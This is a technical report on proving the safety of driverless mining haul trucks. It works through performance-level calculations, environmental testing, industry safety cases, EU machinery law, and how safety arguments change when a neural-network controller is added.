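Having a driver can lower the level of reliability required of a function, because the driver may be able to avoid an injury by steering into a bank or using another brake. Without a driver, the injury may be rated one step harder to avoid. For serious injuries with frequent exposure, that step reduces the permitted failure rate to a tenth of its previous value.

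ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2018), part 1 of ISO 19014, uses the same three judgements. It excludes controls such as windscreen wipers and headlights, partly because the operator would notice if they failed. On a driverless truck, the nearest equivalents are the devices that clean the sensors and light the scene for the cameras, and nobody is in the cab to notice when they stop working. A supplier who copied the exclusion could easily leave these devices out of the assessment.

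DIN's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, lists the revision of part 1 as a final draft. Part 5 will give manufacturers ready-made levels for functions such as stopping, holding still and steering. Its catalogue entry, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, lists a final draft from June 2026 with separate tables for rigid-frame dump trucks. The tables assume common operator controls and typical use, so a supplier of driverless trucks would probably still need its own analysis.

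### Calculating an emergency stop

Suppose a truck's remote emergency stop needs level d. A radio receiver picks up the signal, a safety controller processes it, and a valve applies the brakes. Engineers start with each part's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD). For a part that wears with use, they calculate this from B10D, the number of operations by which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously:

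MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

A valve with a B10D of 150,000 that operates 20,000 times a year has an MTTFD of 75 years. This doesn't mean that a valve lasts 75 years. The mine has to replace it after 7.5 years, when it reaches 150,000 operations. If the receiver and controller each have an MTTFD of 100 years, the three failure rates add up to:

1/100 + 1/100 + 1/75 = 1/30

The chain therefore fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is only level b. Better parts alone would not solve the problem, because ISO 13849 credits a single chain with an MTTFD of at most 100 years, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and level c.

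The usual solution is a second chain that can also stop the truck. But if nothing checks the chains, one can stay broken for years unnoticed. Over the 20-year life that the standard assumes, each chain has a 49% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 24%. That averages 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still level c.

The design therefore also needs diagnostics, automatic checks that find a broken chain and stop the truck while the other one still works. A simplified formula shows how much they help:

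failures per hour ≈ λ²(1 − DC)T + βλ

λ is the failure rate of one chain, DC is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect, T is the 20-year life in hours, and β is the share of failures that disable both chains at once, for example when water gets into a shared connector. With DC = 90% and β = 2%, the first term is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is 0.8 × 10⁻⁷. The total of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ is within level d. Assessors normally take the result from the standard's tables, which use a more detailed model.

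This result depends on how the truck drives. If a runtime monitor stopped the truck unnecessarily every ten minutes, the valve would operate about 36,000 more times a year. The failure rate would rise to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, just inside level d, and the valve would need replacing every 2.7 years.

The calculation assumes failures come from parts that break at known rates, but software does not wear out. A programming error is present in every copy, so two chains that run the same program can fail together. Engineers deal with such errors by controlling how they develop the software, with written requirements, documented code and tests for each requirement. This approach assumes they can trace a fault to a particular design decision or piece of code and correct it.

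Level d also covers only whether the brakes receive the command and apply, not whether the truck then stops in its lane on a wet road.

### Cold chambers, dust and ice

The failure rates hold only if the parts can withstand site conditions. Environmental qualification checks whether they can. Part 3 of ISO 19014 sets the tests for electronics in safety controls, and armies commonly use the US standard MIL-STD-810 for their equipment.

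| Stress | Typical test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Hours at the lowest temperature, then a start | Does the part start and respond in time? |
| Dust | Fine powder blown around a closed housing | Does dust get inside? |
| Vibration | A shaking table, one axis at a time | Does anything break or come loose? |
| Icing | Water sprayed onto a cold part until it freezes | Can the part still work or clear itself? |

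A sensor can pass these tests and still give wrong readings. A lidar with a dust-tight housing can pass the dust test and still report a dust cloud as a wall, because the test concerns only the inside of the housing. A sensor can also survive the shaking table while its bracket bends by half a degree, which shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by 0.44 m. Engineers can check for this by measuring the sensor's alignment before and after the test.

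The icing method in MIL-STD-810 uses layers of clear ice 6 to 75 mm thick. Ice can cause a part to fail in the middle of a temperature range even if it works at both ends, contrary to a common assumption in these tests. Wet snow sticks best near 0 °C, so a test in a dry chamber at −40 °C cannot replace an icing test.

Daimler Truck's *Green light at the Arctic Circle* (2026) describes several weeks of tests on the company's Zetros military trucks in Finland, on icy roads under thick snow and at temperatures down to −20 °C. The team tested the brakes on different surfaces, with the trucks loaded and unloaded, and checked the electronic stability system, which intervenes to prevent skids. They also tested a system that lowers tyre pressure to increase the contact area on snow. In a cold chamber, they started the vehicles at −40 °C.

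Daimler Truck reports that the trucks met all technical parameters, but gives no stopping distances, starting times or pass limits. The cold start is the only test it describes at −40 °C. An army planning to drive at that temperature would still need evidence about braking and steering.

Manufacturers also use winter tests to improve vehicles before selling them. Daimler Truck's *New eArocs 400 proves its capabilities in winter testing* (2026) describes trials of an electric truck at −20 °C that provided data for improving it before series production.

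Laboratory results may not be enough to show that equipment is safe to use in a mine. The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry network, warns in its *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) that many industrial safety components are not rugged enough for mining. It suggests running a system for a set number of hours in an active mine to check its reliability.

### Brakes, steering and the driver

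Whole-vehicle tests show how well the parts work together. For wheeled earth-moving machines, ISO 3450 covers brake tests and ISO 5010 covers steering. The results apply only to the stated vehicle, load and surface, so a good result on a dry road does not show how the vehicle will perform on a slippery one.

The driver is supposed to make up this difference. A driver who sees rain slows down before the ramp, and one who feels the brakes fade can stop and report it. The manufacturer supports the driver with warnings and a manual, and the mine provides training, speed limits and right-of-way rules. This part of the argument relies on people's ability to respond to problems the engineers did not foresee, although ISO 13849 gives the driver no performance level and some drivers make mistakes.

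### A driverless truck under rules

ISO 17757 sets requirements for the machine and the site that replace some of what the driver did. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) is the current edition. The first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), requires a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. After someone uses the stop system, a machine may move again only when an operator acts. The supplier should state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes activate.

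The brakes and steering must also reach safe temperatures and pressures before the machine starts driving itself, which should prevent the problem described earlier of starting with cold, thick oil. The machine also needs an "approach mode", in which it can't move unless someone on board acts. The two trucks that moved off in December 2019 while people were boarding would probably have stayed still if they had been in this mode.

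*Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020) explains how Hitachi argued that its driverless haul truck is safe. The system had too many components for engineers to analyse every possible failure, so they started from what the truck does: accelerate, slow down, steer, stop and raise its body. For each action, they asked what would happen if the truck did not do it, did too much or too little, or did the reverse. A software error, a wrong map and a lost radio message can all make a truck brake too little, so this method covers them together.

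Hitachi arranged the protection in four layers:

| Layer | Provided by | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and training | Mine | Restricted areas, start and stop procedures |
| Barriers and signs | Mine | Gates at the edge of the driverless area |
| Control functions | Supplier | Obstacle detection, stopping when off route |
| Safety functions | Supplier | Remote stop, speed limit near people's vehicles |

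Only the functions in the last layer have a required performance level. Obstacle detection is an ordinary control function, so the safety argument does not depend on proving a failure rate for it. Because the safety functions use separate equipment and their own radio link, engineers can calculate their reliability without analysing the driving software, and can update that software without changing the safety functions.

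This is a sensible way to keep the proof manageable, but it limits what the proof covers. The speed limit applies only near vehicles that transmit their position, so it doesn't guard against hitting a rock or an unequipped vehicle. Each vehicle also measures its own position, presumably by satellite, so a wrong position could keep the limit from applying even if no part had failed.

Ishimoto and Hamada don't publish the required levels, because these depend on the site and the system. They report that mining companies and state regulators accepted the approach, and that the trucks went into commercial use at the Maules Creek coal mine in New South Wales after a trial in Queensland. They give no incident rates from either mine.

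### A stop command in a European mine

*Arguing Operational Safety for Mixed Traffic in Underground Mining*, by Castellanos Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, states a required level of safety. It describes a planned safety case for a tunnel that driverless machines share with vehicles driven by people, with the mining company Boliden as industrial partner. The top claim is that this traffic is acceptably safe. Four branches support it: the machines' own collision avoidance, operator training, traffic rules, and a separate system that stops driverless machines when they come too close to a vehicle with people in it.

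They analyse how the stop command could lead to harm. The system might fail to send it, or send it too late. The resulting requirements are that the command is always available and that the system sends it within t milliseconds of detecting danger.

The paper doesn't give a value for the response time t, but a mine could calculate it. Suppose the system detects danger when a machine moving at 10 m/s is 50 m from a stationary vehicle. If the machine can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, which leaves 2.5 seconds before the brakes must act. At the 0.45 m/s² deceleration of one slide in British Columbia, it would need 111 m, and no response time would be short enough. Even a precise written requirement can therefore depend on an assumption about the road.

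The required level is d. A collision could kill someone and would be hard to avoid, but vehicles carrying people enter the tunnel only a few times during operation. If they entered often, exposure would count as frequent and the required level would rise to e. So a change to the traffic schedule could make the approved hardware inadequate.

For level d, Castellanos Ardila and colleagues propose a Category 3 design, in which no single fault disables the function, like the two checked chains in the example above. The sensors, processor and brakes must each meet level d, and engineers must also evaluate the design as a whole because failure rates add up. Three parts with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour each are within level d, but together they have a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c.

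The paper outlines the argument but leaves much of the evidence for later. It assumes the network is protected, so it does not consider attackers. Including people on foot would require a new analysis. The paper lists wrong vehicle positions among the possible causes of a missing or late stop command. Redundant brakes would not help if the system never detected that the machine was too close.

### What the mine has to show

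Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum advises in its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), that driverless operations should be at least as safe as conventional ones, even when communications fail. The Jimblebar figures show that this comparison depends heavily on which incidents a mine counts.

Under the code, mines should separate driverless machines from people where possible, train everyone affected, and document commissioning tests so that each result can be traced to a version of the system. Its list of risks includes sliding and an intersection that exists only in the control system, both of which appear in the incident records. It gives stopping work in bad weather as an example control but sets no rainfall or friction limit for doing so.

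When part of the system fails, the machine should enter a safe state. The code's glossary allows the machine to keep operating in this state, which suits a truck that would slide if it braked on a wet ramp. But elsewhere the code equates failing safely with shutting down.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group divides the safety case between two parties. The supplier argues that its product is safe for a general use, such as underground mining, within stated limits. The mine argues that the product is safe on its own roads, with its own staff and maintenance. Experience at other sites can't replace the mine's case, because a supplier may not know the site's hazards.

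The group also recommends keeping a log of hazards and the assumptions behind them, then checking those assumptions against operating data. For the European tunnel, one logged assumption would be that vehicles carrying people enter only occasionally. The mine could count how often they enter each month and reopen the analysis if the number rose. After a failure, the mine should give the supplier enough data to reproduce the fault, and it should be able to return to the previous software version.

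The guideline does not cover machine learning or decisions derived from sensors and processing algorithms. The group also says that existing functional safety standards are unsuited to designing new and complex systems such as obstacle detection, yet a driverless truck relies on obstacle detection to avoid any rock or vehicle that doesn't transmit its position.

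## What carries over to a learned controller and what does not

Much of the conventional safety argument still holds when a supplier adds a learned controller, because a brake valve responds to a stop command the same way whether a driver, a written rule or a neural network issued it. The argument fails where it depends on knowing why the software acts as it does, or on a person stepping in when the software is wrong.

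| Step in the conventional argument | Verdict | Extra evidence a learned controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Carries over | Causes that involve no broken part |
| Brakes and steering | Carries over | How often and how hard the controller uses them |
| Emergency stop | Carries over | A circuit that works without the learned software |
| Exclusion zones | Carries over | An independent check that the truck stays inside |
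| Hardware qualification | Carries over, for hardware only | The network's output while the sensor is cold, dusty or iced |
| Service history | Partly | Hours by software version, site and condition |
| Site rules | Partly | Separate equipment that enforces them |
| Failure rates from component data | Does not | Measured error rates in stated conditions |
| Code review against a full specification | Does not, for the network | Requirements for data and performance |
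| Driver as last resort | Does not | Protection that works without a person |

### Brakes, barriers and cold cameras

Hitachi's engineers started their hazard analysis from what a truck could do wrong, such as braking too little. A learned controller can do the same things wrong, so the list of hazards still applies, but there are more possible causes. A truck might enter a ramp too fast because a valve stuck, or because the network misclassified wet clay as dry gravel even though every part was working. In KAN's *Highly-automated mobile machinery* (2025), a German occupational safety publication, a specialist from the French safety institute INRS advises users of driverless machines to identify ground conditions, humidity, temperature and light beforehand. For a learned controller, testers can also use that list to check which conditions the training data covers.

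Brake and steering tests carry over almost unchanged, but the supplier should also check how the controller uses the brakes and steering, because a network that makes many small corrections could wear out a valve much sooner than a human driver would. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires self-propelled machines to brake safely under all permitted load, speed, ground and gradient conditions. A supplier who permits driving on wet clay ramps therefore needs braking results from such ramps, whatever software controls the machine.

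An emergency stop carries over if its circuit is independent of the learned software, as it is on AlphaTruck. Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Under the regulation, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. In two of the 2019 incidents described earlier, stopped trucks started moving again.

A locked gate keeps people out whatever kind of controller drives the trucks inside. For driverless machines, the regulation allows an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both where the risk assessment requires it. The truck also has to stay in the zone, and the controller's own position estimate is weak evidence that it will. A separate position check is better, provided that one false satellite signal can't make both wrong.

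Hardware qualification still applies with a learned controller, but only to the hardware. A camera qualified at −40 °C may work correctly with frost on its lens, but the qualification doesn't show how a network trained without images of frost will perform. Engineers could partly test this with little extra work by placing known targets in front of the camera during the icing test and running the network on the images as the ice forms. They should use the truck's own computer, since heat slowed AlphaTruck's processor enough to cause navigation failures.

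### Old records and site rules

A valve's failure record from another mine is useful if the valve is used similarly there. A network's driving record is harder to reuse because it depends on the software version, the sensors and the conditions. For example, a million hours of driving on dry roads would provide almost no evidence about how the network drives in mud.

Some site rules carry over because equipment can enforce them. A separate limiter can hold a truck to 20 km/h near a workshop even if the network outputs a command for 40. The rule "Drive to the conditions" does not carry over, because it depends on a driver noticing that the road is wet. The mine has to replace it with a measurement, such as rainfall or wheel slip, and a speed limit for each value.

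KAN's publication concludes that the safety of driverless machines still depends heavily on organisational measures such as site rules, because technical protection has gaps. Site rules are therefore more important for a learned controller, even though fewer of them work as written.

### Where component data and code review fail

The calculation for an emergency stop adds the failure rates of a receiver, a controller and a valve, but a neural network has no comparable rate to add. It doesn't wear out, and it can give the same wrong answer every time it receives a particular image. Its error rate depends on how often such images occur, which can change with the weather.

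Redundancy helps less with learned networks than with valves. Suppose two networks each miss 1% of people. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If a tenth of each network's misses are shared, because both learned from recordings that showed no one in muddy clothing, both miss the same person about once in 930 encounters, or 11 times as often.

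Code review fails for a different reason. A network's code is mostly repeated arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, so there is no faulty line to find when it makes a mistake. KAN (2021) wrote that designers of complex learned systems could not satisfactorily explain the systems' behaviour even after the event. Review still works for the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that checks whether an image arrived on time.

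The clearest loss is the driver, who could intervene as a last resort. A remote supervisor is a poor substitute, since a truck at 10 m/s travels 50 m if the supervisor takes five seconds to notice a problem and act. The machinery regulation also prevents suppliers from relying on a supervisor, because it requires a driverless machine to perform its safety functions by itself and limits the supervisor to stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position and state.

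### Three million hours

If nobody can calculate a network's failure rate from its parts, the obvious alternative is to measure it by driving. The 95% bound for test runs has a counterpart for hours. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate λ per hour, the failure-free time needed is:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the least reliable end of performance level d, T is 3 million hours. The last column assumes 100 trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year.

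| Dangerous failures per hour to rule out | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 50 years |

The hours have to represent the conditions in the claim, so five years of driving by a large mining company's fleet may not be enough. If 2% of the fleet's hours are in thick dust, five years include 60,000 dusty hours. With no failures, those hours rule out only failure rates above one in 20,000 hours, which is level a. The fleet would need 250 years to collect 3 million hours in dust.

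The network can also fail during an hour without collisions, and a collision count misses any failure that happens when there is nothing to hit. Suppose a dust cloud would have kept the network from detecting a person behind it, but nobody was there. The detection function failed, but the truck drove on and its record showed nothing unusual.

These problems weaken the evidence from even very large totals. EACON claims 120 million km for its trucks, which at an average of 20 km/h would be 6 million hours, twice the figure above. But the announcement includes no count of dangerous failures, and the trucks presumably ran many software versions in many places.

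### After retraining or a move to another mine

Retraining can change a network's output for any input, including inputs the old version handled well. If a mine retrains every month, its 100 trucks drive about 50,000 hours with each version. Even a month without failures rules out only failure rates above 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The RACER teams could retrain in a day, during which this fleet would drive about 1,600 hours.

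The old version's test record keeps some value if the developer can show that the new version behaves similarly. One way is to run both versions on the same recordings and examine every difference in their outputs. At 10 frames a second, a disagreement on 0.1% of frames gives 36 frames to examine per hour of recording, many of them consecutive. This can expose new mistakes only in conditions that the recordings cover.

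| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New valve of the same type | Almost all | Function check |
| Retrained network | Hazard list, brakes, emergency stop, zones | Driving tests; monitor limits |
| Different lidar model | Brakes, emergency stop, zones | Dust filter settings; tests of every network that uses the lidar |
| Higher permitted speed | Hardware qualification | Stopping and detection distances; driving tests |
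| Move to another mine | Hardware qualification, if the climate is similar | Zones, ground, dust, traffic; driving tests |

The monitor is easy to overlook after retraining the controller. A monitor that measures distance from the training data often uses features computed by the driving network. Retraining changes those features, so the old averages and alarm limits no longer apply, even if the monitor's code is unchanged.

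The regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. A mine would benefit from keeping the training data list and test results with each version, since a version number alone doesn't identify them.

### Methods written for learned software

The Global Mining Guidelines Group leaves machine learning out of its system safety guideline, so mines have to borrow methods from road vehicles, defence and academic research.

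ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs without a fault. Engineers look for a weakness in the function and a triggering condition that exposes it. For the camera, the weakness is that the network never learned what frost looks like, and the trigger is frost. Engineers then try to reduce both known and undiscovered hazardous situations. This fills the largest gap in the conventional hazard analysis, although no standard provides a way to confirm that a team has found every trigger.

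Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method from the University of York called AMLAS. They start from the observation that learned software replaces a detailed specification with data, so engineers have to justify the data as they would a specification. The method has six stages:

1. State what the learned component must do for the vehicle to be safe.
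2. Turn this into measurable requirements for the network.
3. Show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough.
4. Justify how the team trained the network.
5. Test it on data it has not seen.
6. Check that it still meets the safety requirements in the vehicle.

The example is a stop sign detector. It must locate a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The second stage turns these requirements into a minimum average precision of 0.90, which the network must maintain over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and sign damage. Those ranges make 1,728 combinations.

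An off-road team could copy this structure, but should be careful with the numbers. If testers pool all frames, a detector can reach 95% by detecting 19 of 20 people in every frame and missing the other person entirely, so the requirement for people should apply to each encounter. The example also grades rain and fog as low, medium or high, whereas a dust requirement should give transmittance. AMLAS mainly covers networks trained in advance on labelled data, so it suits SALON, which learns while it drives, less well.

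ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers similar topics for mass-produced road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to the same stop-sign detector. Developers define the permitted inputs by outside conditions and by the format and quality of the data. They must also report any conditions in which the network falls short, so that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle can compensate. For example, if a network misses people when transmittance is below 50%, the vehicle engineers can make the truck stop when it falls that low.

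Hawkins leaves random hardware faults to the existing road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, which supports the division in the table of verdicts. Haul trucks fall outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so a mine can use its method but can't claim compliance. A Serbian standards listing shows that ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that drive or operate themselves. It lists topics that a safety case must address, but leaves developers to choose the tests and pass limits. It is most useful for finding gaps in a safety case, such as an overlooked hazard during maintenance.

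Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazards, a learned sensor, a monitor and later changes to the system. Each argument links a claim to evidence and lists "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the truck hit a dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence gives the claim less support, such as the fact that every dummy in a test wore clean, bright clothing.

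This method is the most useful one for unfamiliar conditions because it shows doubts that a pass mark would conceal. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for turning the remaining doubts into a single confidence figure are still being researched. Reviewers will often have to judge whether a doubt is small enough to accept.

### European law from January 2027

The European machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers driverless haul trucks sold in the European Union, but excludes machines specially designed for the military or police. It also excludes farm and forestry tractors where a separate law covers them.

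The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety function is one that provides protection and could increase the risk if it fails. A learned detector that stops the truck for people would count, but a learned route planner might not. The assessment covers only the learned safety system.

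It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the truck enters service. In the preamble, the European Union excludes software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn in service, which favours exclusion, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The preamble's reasons for outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, and both apply to a frozen network.

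The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that the term has no official definition and adopts a working definition that includes training before use. The institute sells these assessments, so it benefits from a broad definition, but its reading fits the reasons given in the preamble better than the narrow reading does. A supplier planning a learned person detector would be wise to assume that the detector needs outside assessment.

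Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions, and its notes on driverless machines were unfinished. Industry associations had asked to delay the provisions on self-evolving functions by at least 24 months, but trade unions opposed the delay. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations had dropped this request by March 2026 without giving a reason.

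The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the machinery regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must add these more detailed requirements through a further legal act, which should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the machinery regulation's general safety requirements still apply to trucks with learned safety functions.

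Under this law, retraining counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a need for significant new protection. Planned updates belong in the original risk assessment, so a manufacturer could plan monthly retraining but would have to assess in advance the risks of networks that don't yet exist. A sensible way to do this is to decide beforehand which tests and limits every new version must meet. A mine that retrained the network on its own initiative might have to carry out the new conformity assessment itself.

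### Arguing that the truck does not hit a person in dust

The claim "The truck does not hit a person in dust" is too vague to prove or disprove. A more exact version might be "While transmittance over a 10 m path is at least 50% and the trucks drive at no more than 6 m/s, the mine's 100 trucks will together hit a person at most once in 100 years." The trucks must stop when transmittance falls below 50%.

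The speed depends on the distance at which a truck can detect a person. If tests show that it detects a dark-clothed dummy lying on the road at 12 m in the densest permitted dust, then with a one-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.3, it can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 6 m/s. KAN's publication calls for dummies that represent standing, lying and kneeling people, including children, in everyday clothing. A mine could add dummies dressed as workers in muddy overalls, because a dust filter might delete their reflections.

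The number of collisions depends on how often a person is in a truck's path and how often the truck then fails to stop:

collisions per year = encounters per year × share of encounters that end in a collision

If the truck stops in all of 300 staged encounters, the share of encounters in which it fails to stop is below 1% with 95% confidence. The mine then has to show that a person is in the path of any of its trucks in dust less than once a year. By the same calculation as before, this takes three years without an encounter. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of one collision in 100 years, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

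Showing the same result by counting collisions alone would take 300 collision-free years. An argument that uses both the gates and the detector needs far less evidence. But if people enter the path once a month, the same detector supports a claim of only one collision in about eight years. The mine would then need 3,600 encounters without a failure to restore the original claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
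|---|---|---|
| People are rarely in the path | Locked gates, entry logs, location tags | Someone leaves a broken-down vehicle; nobody sees the encounter |
| The truck slows or stops as dust thickens | Comparison with a roadside transmittance meter | Dust ahead is denser than dust at the truck |
| It detects a person within 12 m | 300 encounters with varied dummies | Runs on one afternoon share the same dust; real workers look different |
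| The brakes receive the command | Performance level calculation | Wear faster than assumed |
| The truck stops in 12 m | Loaded braking tests on the site's roads | A watered stretch next to a dry, dusty one |

The doubt about encounters is the most serious because the trucks' own logs may not reveal the problem. If the trucks' sensors miss people in dust, their logs will miss those people too, and the encounter count will be too low. The mine therefore needs an independent count, such as one from location tags or fixed thermal cameras. The next most serious doubt is about uneven dust. A truck could leave clear air at 10 m/s and meet a person just inside a cloud, so it has to slow before the cloud as if someone were standing there.

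A supplier with an independent count, varied test days and a measured road surface could defend this claim for a fenced haul road, but not for a construction site where people walk among the machines every day.

### Keep learning outside the safety functions, or assure it

Engineers disagree about whether a safety argument should rely on a network at all. One approach extends Hitachi's arrangement to a learned controller. The network drives, but a conventional monitor between it and the brakes enforces speed limits, boundaries and distances from tagged vehicles. The monitor's reliability calculation remains valid when the network is retrained, provided the monitor doesn't use the network's outputs.

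According to DGUV Forum, a German accident insurance magazine, AI assistance systems let companies benefit from AI without a rigorous safety proof. The European rules give companies another reason to use such systems, because learned software that is not part of the safety functions is exempt from the mandatory third-party assessment.

The opposing approach is to assure the network itself, using methods such as AMLAS. The argument for it is that a conventional monitor protects only against hazards it can detect, so a monitor that relies on tags will miss a person without one. However, a few hundred encounters can show only that the network's miss rate is below about 1%, which is useful where a locked gate keeps people out but far too high where people are often in the way.

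Detecting a person in dust is difficult under both approaches. In clear air, a rule that stops the truck for any object above a certain height would detect a standing person without learned software. In dust, the same rule also stops the truck for dust clouds, and a filter that removes the clouds may remove the person too. If engineers use a learned filter, the monitor depends on a network, and the monitor's calculated failure rate no longer covers the whole function. Calling the network an assistance system wouldn't change this, because the mine would still rely on it to protect people. According to KAN's publication, current assistance systems on farm machines don't detect people reliably enough for that purpose.

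A radar with a fixed threshold may be a better conventional monitor here because dust barely affects it. But the supplier would have to show that it detects a person lying near a rock or a steel barrier. If the supplier can't show this, the mine has to keep people out by physical means, slow the trucks to a walking pace in dust, or assure the learned detector.

Tall grass is harder for the conventional approach, because a vehicle that follows a height rule can't cross an overgrown field. For an army vehicle or a forestry machine, a learned classifier may be the only practical option, and it has to be assured.

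The conventional approach is better for thawed mud, because assurance work on a camera network can't add information that the images lack. The mine could put a temperature probe in the ground and ban loaded trucks when the reading is above a set value, which requires no perception. A probe measures only one spot, so the mine would need several, plus a margin for shaded or wetter ground.

These cases favour the conventional approach wherever a simple measurement can reveal the hazard, which is more often than a focus on cameras and lidar might suggest. Where no such measurement exists, the supplier should assure the network for a narrow claim and reduce how often anyone depends on it. The network should also be able to slow the truck but not cancel a conventional stop or raise a speed limit. A bad new version could then cause needless stops, which are dangerous on an icy ramp, but it could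 not remove the existing protection.
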